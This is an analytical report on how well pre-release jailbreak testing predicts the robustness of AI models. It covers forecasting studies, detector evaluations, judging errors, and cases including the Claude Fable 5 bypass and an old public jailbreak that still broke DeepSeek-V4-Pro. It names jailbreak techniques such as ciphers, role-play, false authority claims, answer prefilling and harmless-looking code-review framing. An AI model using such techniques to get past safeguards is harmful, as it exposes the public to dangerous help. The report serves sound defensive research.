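Once organizers save the winning attacks and run them on later models, the contest becomes a static test. Gray Swan plans to add new attacks from further contests and keeps most of its attacks private, which prevents outsiders from training on them. But it gives attack data to the companies whose models it tests. A company that trains on those attacks will do better on the benchmark, whether or not its model is more robust to other attacks.

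Individual attacks are also unreliable. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and many that succeeded failed when repeated on the same model. A low benchmark score can therefore partly reflect attacks that succeeded by luck the first time.

Such scores are hard to interpret. The saved attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not one of the 13 models in the 2026 contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may be much more robust, or it may resist these attacks but still be vulnerable to others. Participants were able to adapt their attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro during the contest, but not to Gemini 3 Pro.

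## Attempts to forecast attack success

Running a contest's winning attacks on a newer model is an informal forecast, and usually nobody checks it against what attackers later achieve. Several studies have checked their predictions. Most of them predict how well known attacks will work on a new model or how success grows with more attempts, and few predict how well a defense will work against a new attack.

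### New models, familiar attacks

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried to build a fixed set of prompts that would jailbreak models they had not used to build it. They ran four published single-message attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, using four small open models. They then ranked the resulting prompts by how many of these models each one broke, and kept the top 500.

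One way to forecast attack success is to choose prompts that broke several models and predict that they will also break the next one. On ten held-out models, the chosen prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the same pool. For multi-message attacks, selection raised the average from 46.0% to 77.5%.

The result held without models from the same family in the development group. When the team removed both Llama models and rebuilt the set, success on a larger Llama model fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. The ranking of models was also fairly stable. Only 4 of the 45 pairs of held-out models changed order under a new set that shared no prompts with the first.

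The one large exception was a version of Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers, which ranked as the safest model because only 7.0% of the prompts worked on it. Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers on every request they tried. Prompts that had worked on four ordinary models were therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do to a defended model.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a model's attack success rate from its answers to a few prompts, called probes. The method has three steps:

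1. Send the same probes to every model and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Place the models on a map, so that models with similar answers are close together.
3. Estimate the new model's success rate from the known rates of models near it, and average this with the share of probes that jailbroke the new model directly.

The researchers tested this on 79 models. They repeatedly chose 50 at random to build the forecast, then predicted attack success rates for the other 29. The actual rates came from 2,622 attack prompts. One task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the method scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50.

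The map helps most when there are few probes. Compared with counting successes among the probes, it reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five probes but only 0.3 points with 50. Harmless probes worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so the map seems to reflect a model's general behavior rather than a weakness to one kind of request.

This is good evidence about new models facing attacks from the same pool, but weaker evidence about future models, because the researchers split the models at random rather than by release date. The attack success rate may also differ between a model and a product built on it. In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues gave one small model 100 different system prompts, and the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%.

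In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) study individual prompts. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, with ten answers per prompt. They measured a prompt's strength by its average score on one model, then tested how well that strength predicted success on another. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts internally.

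Strength was always a good predictor when two models were very similar. When they were less similar, it predicted well for some pairs and badly for others. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, and attacks developed on the imitator worked better on the original. An attacker who cannot practice on a commercial system might therefore build a substitute from its ordinary answers, although the experiment covered only three pairs of open models.

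### More attempts with the same attack

Repeated attempts help less than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts, as in CAISI's test of agent hijacking. The formula gives the success rate after N tries if every request has the same chance p of succeeding on each try, but some requests succeed right away and others almost never do.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They assume that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that remain unbroken then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). If n tries per request give a success rate of ASR(n), the forecast for a larger number N is

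ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The researchers estimate α from the number of successes on each request. Suppose 100 tries succeed on 60% of requests and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. For 10,000 tries it is 90%.

Forecasts of attack success at 1,000 tries, based on results from 100 tries, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, was off by 12.0 points. It underestimates the risk because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed.

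Which attack was more successful also depended on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization did worse on a single try than strings written by a specially trained model. By 15 tries it had overtaken them, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the model-written strings. Judging by a single try would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which attack was more dangerous when used by a persistent attacker.

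Developers test hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, but users may send billions of queries a day, so testing can miss rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how dangerous the worst of many different prompts will be. A prompt that the model refuses in every test may still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of working, and the method uses these small chances. The Good-Turing estimate, by contrast, uses only how often each family has appeared.

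Let Q(n) be the chance of success that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

log Q(n) = −c × n^(−k),

where c and k are positive constants. The researchers fit them to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10^(−4) and 10^(−3), so testing ten times as many prompts shrank the exponent by a quarter. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10^(−2.25), or about 1 in 180, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000.

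Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 in 50 could mean anything from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that extrapolated from all the prompts rather than only the riskiest.

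Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test with full answers, the researchers predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work on more than half of tries, and they were right 75% of the time.

Both methods require later attempts to come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, and Feng and colleagues warn that their estimates may change if the requests change. Neither method can predict attacks from a family that the source never produces.

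### Attacks that appear later

Splitting attacks by date comes closer to testing new families of attack. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The detector missed about 27 times as many jailbreaks at the end, but it still caught almost 95% of them. Known attacks were a fairly good guide to later ones in this dataset, partly because many of the later attacks were not very new. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for prompts that worked. The researchers sampled templates for each day according to their votes, so a popular one could reappear months later with a different request. They also assumed that attackers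 did not know about the detector.

Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications kept its detection rate at 99.7% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, as good as retraining with correct labels. This works only if attacks change gradually. A detector that mistakes a new kind of attack for a harmless prompt will then train on that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from their dataset, which they had deliberately limited to attacks written by people. The detector caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful answers, and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. Both attacks were published in 2023, so a test split by date can still miss a family that existed at the time.

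A different method caught 79% and 51% of these attacks. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if enough of the combined prompts also produce harmful answers. This method detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording, but only after the model has given a harmful answer.

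### Whether a few attacks can represent the rest

Testing every attack against every defense takes many runs, so researchers sometimes test only a few attacks that represent larger groups. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sorted 19 attacks into five groups and ran them on six models without added defenses. They dropped one group, chose five attacks from the other four, and used them to compare combinations of 15 defenses.

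The table shows the success rates, in percent, for one group of attacks. Attackers develop the prompts on a model whose internals they can access, then use them on other models. Luo and Han chose Adaptive and DSN to represent the group.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
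| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 19 | 26 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| I-GCG | 91 | 3 | 8 | 74 | 8 | 2 |

One attack's success rate can be a very poor predictor of another's, even within the same group. A developer who tested Llama 2 only with Adaptive would see a success rate of 2% and miss the model's vulnerability to DSN, which succeeded on 97% of requests. Across the six models, the rank correlation between Adaptive and DSN is −0.03, or almost no relationship. But the correlation between DSN and GCG is 0.77, so models more vulnerable to one of those two attacks tend to be more vulnerable to the other.

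The chosen attacks were better at estimating the worst case. In all four groups and on all six models, the best chosen attack came within five percentage points of the best attack in its group. This is partly because Luo and Han chose the attacks using these same results. The models also had no defenses, and Luo and Han acknowledge that their selection may miss attacks that work against particular defenses.

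They dropped persona prompts, which did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The main comparison of defenses therefore left these prompts out, even though it used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where the best persona prompt still succeeded on 99% and 64% of requests, respectively.

Luo and Han's most protective combination of defenses reduced the success of the five attacks by 97.4% on average. They then tested it on two newer models with a different set of requests, and it reduced attack success by 100.0% and 96.3%. This supports a forecast for new models and new requests, but both tests used the same five attacks. Researchers would need to run the remaining 14 attacks against the finished defenses to find out whether the five can represent them.

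### How measurement can spoil a forecast

A forecast can match the measured success rate even when the measurement is wrong. Feng and colleagues measured attack success on Llama 3.1 after 1,000 tries with random changes to letters. The rate was 97.6% with one automatic judge and 88.0% with another, and their forecasts were 96.4% and 88.9%, respectively. Each forecast was close to the rate measured with the same judge, but this doesn't show which judge was right.

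Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judging errors. If a judge recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, a true success rate of a produces an expected measured rate of

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose a judge counts 90% of successful attacks (t) and 5% of failed attacks (f) as successes, and a new defense lowers the true attack success rate from 50% to 1%. The measured rate falls from 47.5% to about 5.9%, so a fiftyfold improvement looks like an eightfold one. About 85% of the remaining measured successes are failed attacks that the judge misclassified.

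A developer who knows t and f can correct for this, but both may vary with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error on other models. They also suspect that attacks using meaningless strings produce more confused answers that judges wrongly count as successes. A correction worked out on one attack family could therefore be wrong for another.

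Small errors in judging whether an attack succeeded matter much more when attacks are repeated. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attacks as successful, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests within 1,000 tries each. Extrapolating to more tries would then predict further successes that are only judging errors.

An attack can also look more effective than it is if it gets more tries than the plain requests it is compared with. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In Chu and colleagues' earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% with a similar number of tries, while plain requests scored 31% with one try each. The two teams used different judges, but much of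 the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries. The same effect appears in Luo and Han's results, where plain requests to Vicuna succeeded 58% of the time within five tries and 98% within 80. None of the four attacks written by language models did as well with 80 tries.

Two systems with the same attack success rate on one try can differ greatly after many tries. Suppose each try at any request has a 20% chance of success on one system, while on another, 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 49 tries per request, attacks will have succeeded on practically every request to the first system but still only 20% of requests to the second.

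The test requests may not measure the behavior being forecast. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities that OpenAI's rules supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category and found that only one would clearly break the rules if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering those two is not a jailbreak, and a high success rate on them is no reason to expect a high rate on requests for dangerous help.

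## Safeguards on released models: tests before release and breaks after

Once a company releases a model, anyone can attack it for as long as they like, including with methods that no tester thought of. Comparing the company's claims before release with what attackers achieved afterwards can therefore show whether the earlier tests predicted robustness. Few companies publish enough for this comparison, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about a defense called Constitutional Classifiers and about Claude Fable 5, a model it had to withdraw for almost three weeks.

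### Training detectors on rules about content

The defense in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) consists of two detectors. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The training data comes from a "constitution", a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The rules might allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful requests and answers. The researchers translate some of these, rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the detectors on the results.

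The developers still use known attacks, but they mainly have to cover kinds of harm, as with Circuit Breakers. They hope that a dangerous answer about chemical weapons will be recognizable whatever jailbreak produced it.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use, so the team built a lighter version.

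In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the detectors and 4.4% succeeded with the lighter version of the detectors. The lighter version raised the share of ordinary users' requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing telltale words with harmless ones, all of them well known.

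The two results are statistically compatible, although a forecast of no universal jailbreaks based on the first would have been wrong within a week. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000/3700), or 44%. After 3,000 hours without a success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each spent an hour on the task would find about ten.

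This calculation treats every hour of attack as equal, although attackers differ greatly in skill. The two tests also used different versions of the defense. The prototype that survived the first test was stricter than the version practical enough to deploy, which most needed testing.

The 4.4% success rate was an even worse indicator of whether a universal jailbreak existed, because it averaged results over thousands of prompts.

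### The 2026 successor

The original output detector checked answers without the questions that prompted them, so it could miss a harmful answer that was disguised or split into pieces that looked harmless separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a detector that checks the question and answer together. To save computing power, a lightweight detector screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a detector that uses more computation. The system also uses probes that read the model's internal activity.

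The new system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, making about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

The following month, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers. Hours of human red-teaming are therefore a poor guide to how long a defense will last once someone automates the search.

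### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safeguards had to keep the public from using the most dangerous of these abilities.

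Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations red-teamed those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. The company added that narrower jailbreaks were possible with every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

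On June 12, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

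Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its staff found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic argued that if all the leading developers had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt.

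Concern is also reasonable, because the safeguards were the main thing separating ordinary users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and outsiders had found a gap within three days. A demonstration on easy vulnerabilities doesn't show whether the same technique would work on harder ones. Anthropic later found that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but that finding covers only the cases its staff reviewed.

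The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure is for a known attack, measured after the developer had trained a detector to stop it. It does not measure how often altered versions succeed, and in the *Rapid Response* experiment altered attacks succeeded much more often than familiar ones.

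### Whether a list would have included the bypass

Anthropic described the technique on June 12 as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Most of the taxonomies described earlier have a category that fits it. Giarrusso and colleagues include a technique for presenting a request as research or some other harmless activity. Rao and colleagues would probably call it pragmatic, because the request presents one task as another.

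A developer could therefore have reported full coverage of either taxonomy and still missed the bypass. To find it, a tester would have had to combine this ordinary framing with the right kind of task, on code that contained suitable flaws. A list of harms would not have helped by itself either, since any list of cyber risks would obviously include "finding vulnerabilities".

The request may not have been a disguise. Programmers ask models to find and fix flaws every day, and an attacker can use the same answer. Such "dual-use" tasks are common in cybersecurity. Anthropic's guide to the classifiers, published after the redeployment, sorts requests into four categories.

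| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
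| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches low-risk material first. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which led to more false positives.

The attack success rate also depends on whether testers count requests in the margin, which the classifiers should block too. A jailbreak that unlocks only harmless debugging counts as a success if they do, and as a failure if they count only the first two categories.

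Anthropic places the Amazon bypass within the margin and calls it a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That description fits the vulnerabilities, which other models could also find, better than it fits the exploit code. The guide lists exploit development as high-risk, and according to the guide, the company blocks automatic exploit generation. The guide exempts vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not exploits they can write. The bypass therefore seems to have produced one output that the classifiers should have blocked under Anthropic's own categories, even if it was of little use to an attacker.

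No one has shown that Anthropic's pre-release claim was false. Anthropic had said that testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of abilities, and the Amazon technique was not universal. Many readers probably assumed the claim covered more than universal jailbreaks that testers had found. Anyone who took "thousands of hours" of testing to mean that nothing forbidden would get through was assuming something Anthropic had explicitly declined to claim.

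But the company's account of the bypass changed. In its first statement, the company mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and said that no jailbreak reported to it had led to a harmful result. It did not mention the exploit code until its June 30 account, after more than two weeks of review.

### Grading severity

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

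- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad or easy it is.

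Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for the same reason.

Severity on this scale therefore depends on the other models available as well as on the safeguard. NIST reports that, in a joint UK and US test, the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 allowed help with developing exploits. A jailbreak of another model that gave only the same level of help would score low. But Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. A jailbreak that unlocked those models' full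 abilities could still help an attacker a great deal.

A pre-release test could use the same four questions to report the worst jailbreak found as well as the average success rate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws.

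### What it costs to break four leading models

The Fable 5 dispute concerned one model, and much of the evidence came from its developer. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI compared companies by running the same attacks on four leading models, using combinations of the 67 components described earlier. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

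The attacks were attempts to get help with threats in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on a small sample of requests from one domain. If it succeeded on half of them, they tested it on a larger sample, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tested it on all 72 requests in the domain. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

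| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Known attacks can still reveal differences in robustness between models. The attacks were static, and most of their components came from published papers, code and online forums, yet the estimated cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. A universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyber requests alone cost about $24.

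The results for the two strongest models are much less precise. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be up to 0.3%, by the rule of three. With more than 100 million valid combinations, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is also a statistical lower limit that depends on how many combinations the team tried, so an attacker who spent that much would not necessarily succeed.

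Judging errors also made the count conservative. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was harmful, and together they missed 23.6% of the answers that people had labeled as successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%.

The problem was worst in biology, where the graders missed 33% of successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67%, below the threshold. Ten combinations did reach the threshold on Grok 4.3, an earlier version, so the graders must have missed fewer successes for some attacks than for others. No combination reached it on Grok 4.5, but with so many successes missed, this is weak evidence that the model is safe in biology. In the other four domains, expert combinations produced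 about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

The test also left out attacks that adapt to a live target. Timm and colleagues note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress, so they are the most likely to show a difference in robustness between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. One of its authors also worked on the FAR.AI test, in which 1,500 combinations of known techniques had produced no universal jailbreak. A perfect score on the test therefore did not rule out a universal jailbreak in one of the five domains it covered.

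*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter account of the test, states that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defense. The team built its attacks from a list of known techniques, so this result was almost inevitable and is not evidence that the models' other weaknesses are also of known kinds. It is still useful to the companies whose models failed, because they can copy defenses that their competitors already use.

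The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random, so they work better for comparing models than as actual prices. The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini, so an experienced attacker would probably pay much less.

### An old jailbreak that still worked

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first sent it plainly worded requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused them all. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak.

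| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media as an attack on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. Timm and colleagues had assumed developers would at least block the exact wording, but DeepSeek apparently had not. The new model was so compliant once jailbroken that Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken model to write harmful requests for their own test.

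A test with a single well-known jailbreak would have revealed this weakness before release. A developer who tested the model only with plain requests would have measured an attack success rate of zero, even though attackers could break it almost every time. The consequences also last longer than they would for a model like Fable 5, because anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its developer can release a better version but cannot fix the copies people already have.

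### Time as a measure of robustness

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a December talk on the institute's work, reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The jailbreak time for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the institute had still broken every system it tested.

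Davies attributes the progress to the companies' effort and investment, not to smarter models. In a contest run with Gray Swan, the models' capability test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Timm and colleagues similarly attribute the two strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July.

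The gap between biological and other requests is a problem for any single robustness score. Companies have concentrated their defenses on a few severe risks, so a model's results on biological weapons requests may predict its results on fraud or harassment very poorly, even with the same jailbreak.

Time to the first break can distinguish between models that all eventually fail. A model that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts seven hours can both have an attack success rate of 100%. But the time depends on who is attacking. The institute's experts took seven hours, while Anthropic's participants spent thousands of hours, although the models and the definitions of success may differ. The measure also describes only the first break. The DeepSeek attack took 15 minutes because someone else had already developed the attack and published it.

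### Success rates on the newest models

Gray Swan, the company behind several of the contests described earlier, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the results for three models added in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
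| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because the two tests measure different things. A model would have a 3% success rate and no universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's definition if every attack worked 3% of the time. The same would be true if 94% of attacks never worked and the rest worked on half of all requests.

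An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 2.9% chance of success, will succeed at least once between 2.9% and 29% of the time, depending on how much the attempts overlap.

Gray Swan recorded 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) during its latest contest, held from November 16 to 27. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) achieved at least one break. Most people who try to jailbreak a current model may therefore fail, even though a minority succeed very often.

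### How much these cases can prove

These cases cover only a handful of companies, and the evidence before and after release rarely comes from equally thorough tests. The two Constitutional Classifiers experiments come closest to meeting that standard, but the defense changed between them. The cases also cannot show which kind of testing made a model robust, because companies that test thoroughly also tend to spend more on defenses.

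Most of the organizations reporting results have an interest in them. Anthropic supplied the account of the Amazon bypass, the tests showing that other models could do the same, and the statement that CAISI's researchers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeated that statement with Anthropic as its source. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, also offers Claude through its cloud service and is helping to write the severity scale. Gray Swan sells protection against the attacks it measures. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards.

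Timm and colleagues left details of their successful jailbreaks out of the public report, though they shared them with the companies and offer them to governments and established researchers. Withholding the details is reasonable because a published jailbreak can be copied within minutes, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether two teams found the same weakness or whether a break was new.

Attackers also have reasons to keep jailbreaks secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that they may save their strongest methods for more capable models, in which case current safeguards look better than they are. Waiting is risky, because a jailbreak loses value as safeguards improve and may stop working before anyone uses it. Nobody knows how many attackers accept that risk. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted, so the absence of a known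 universal jailbreak at that point is very weak evidence that patient attackers had none.
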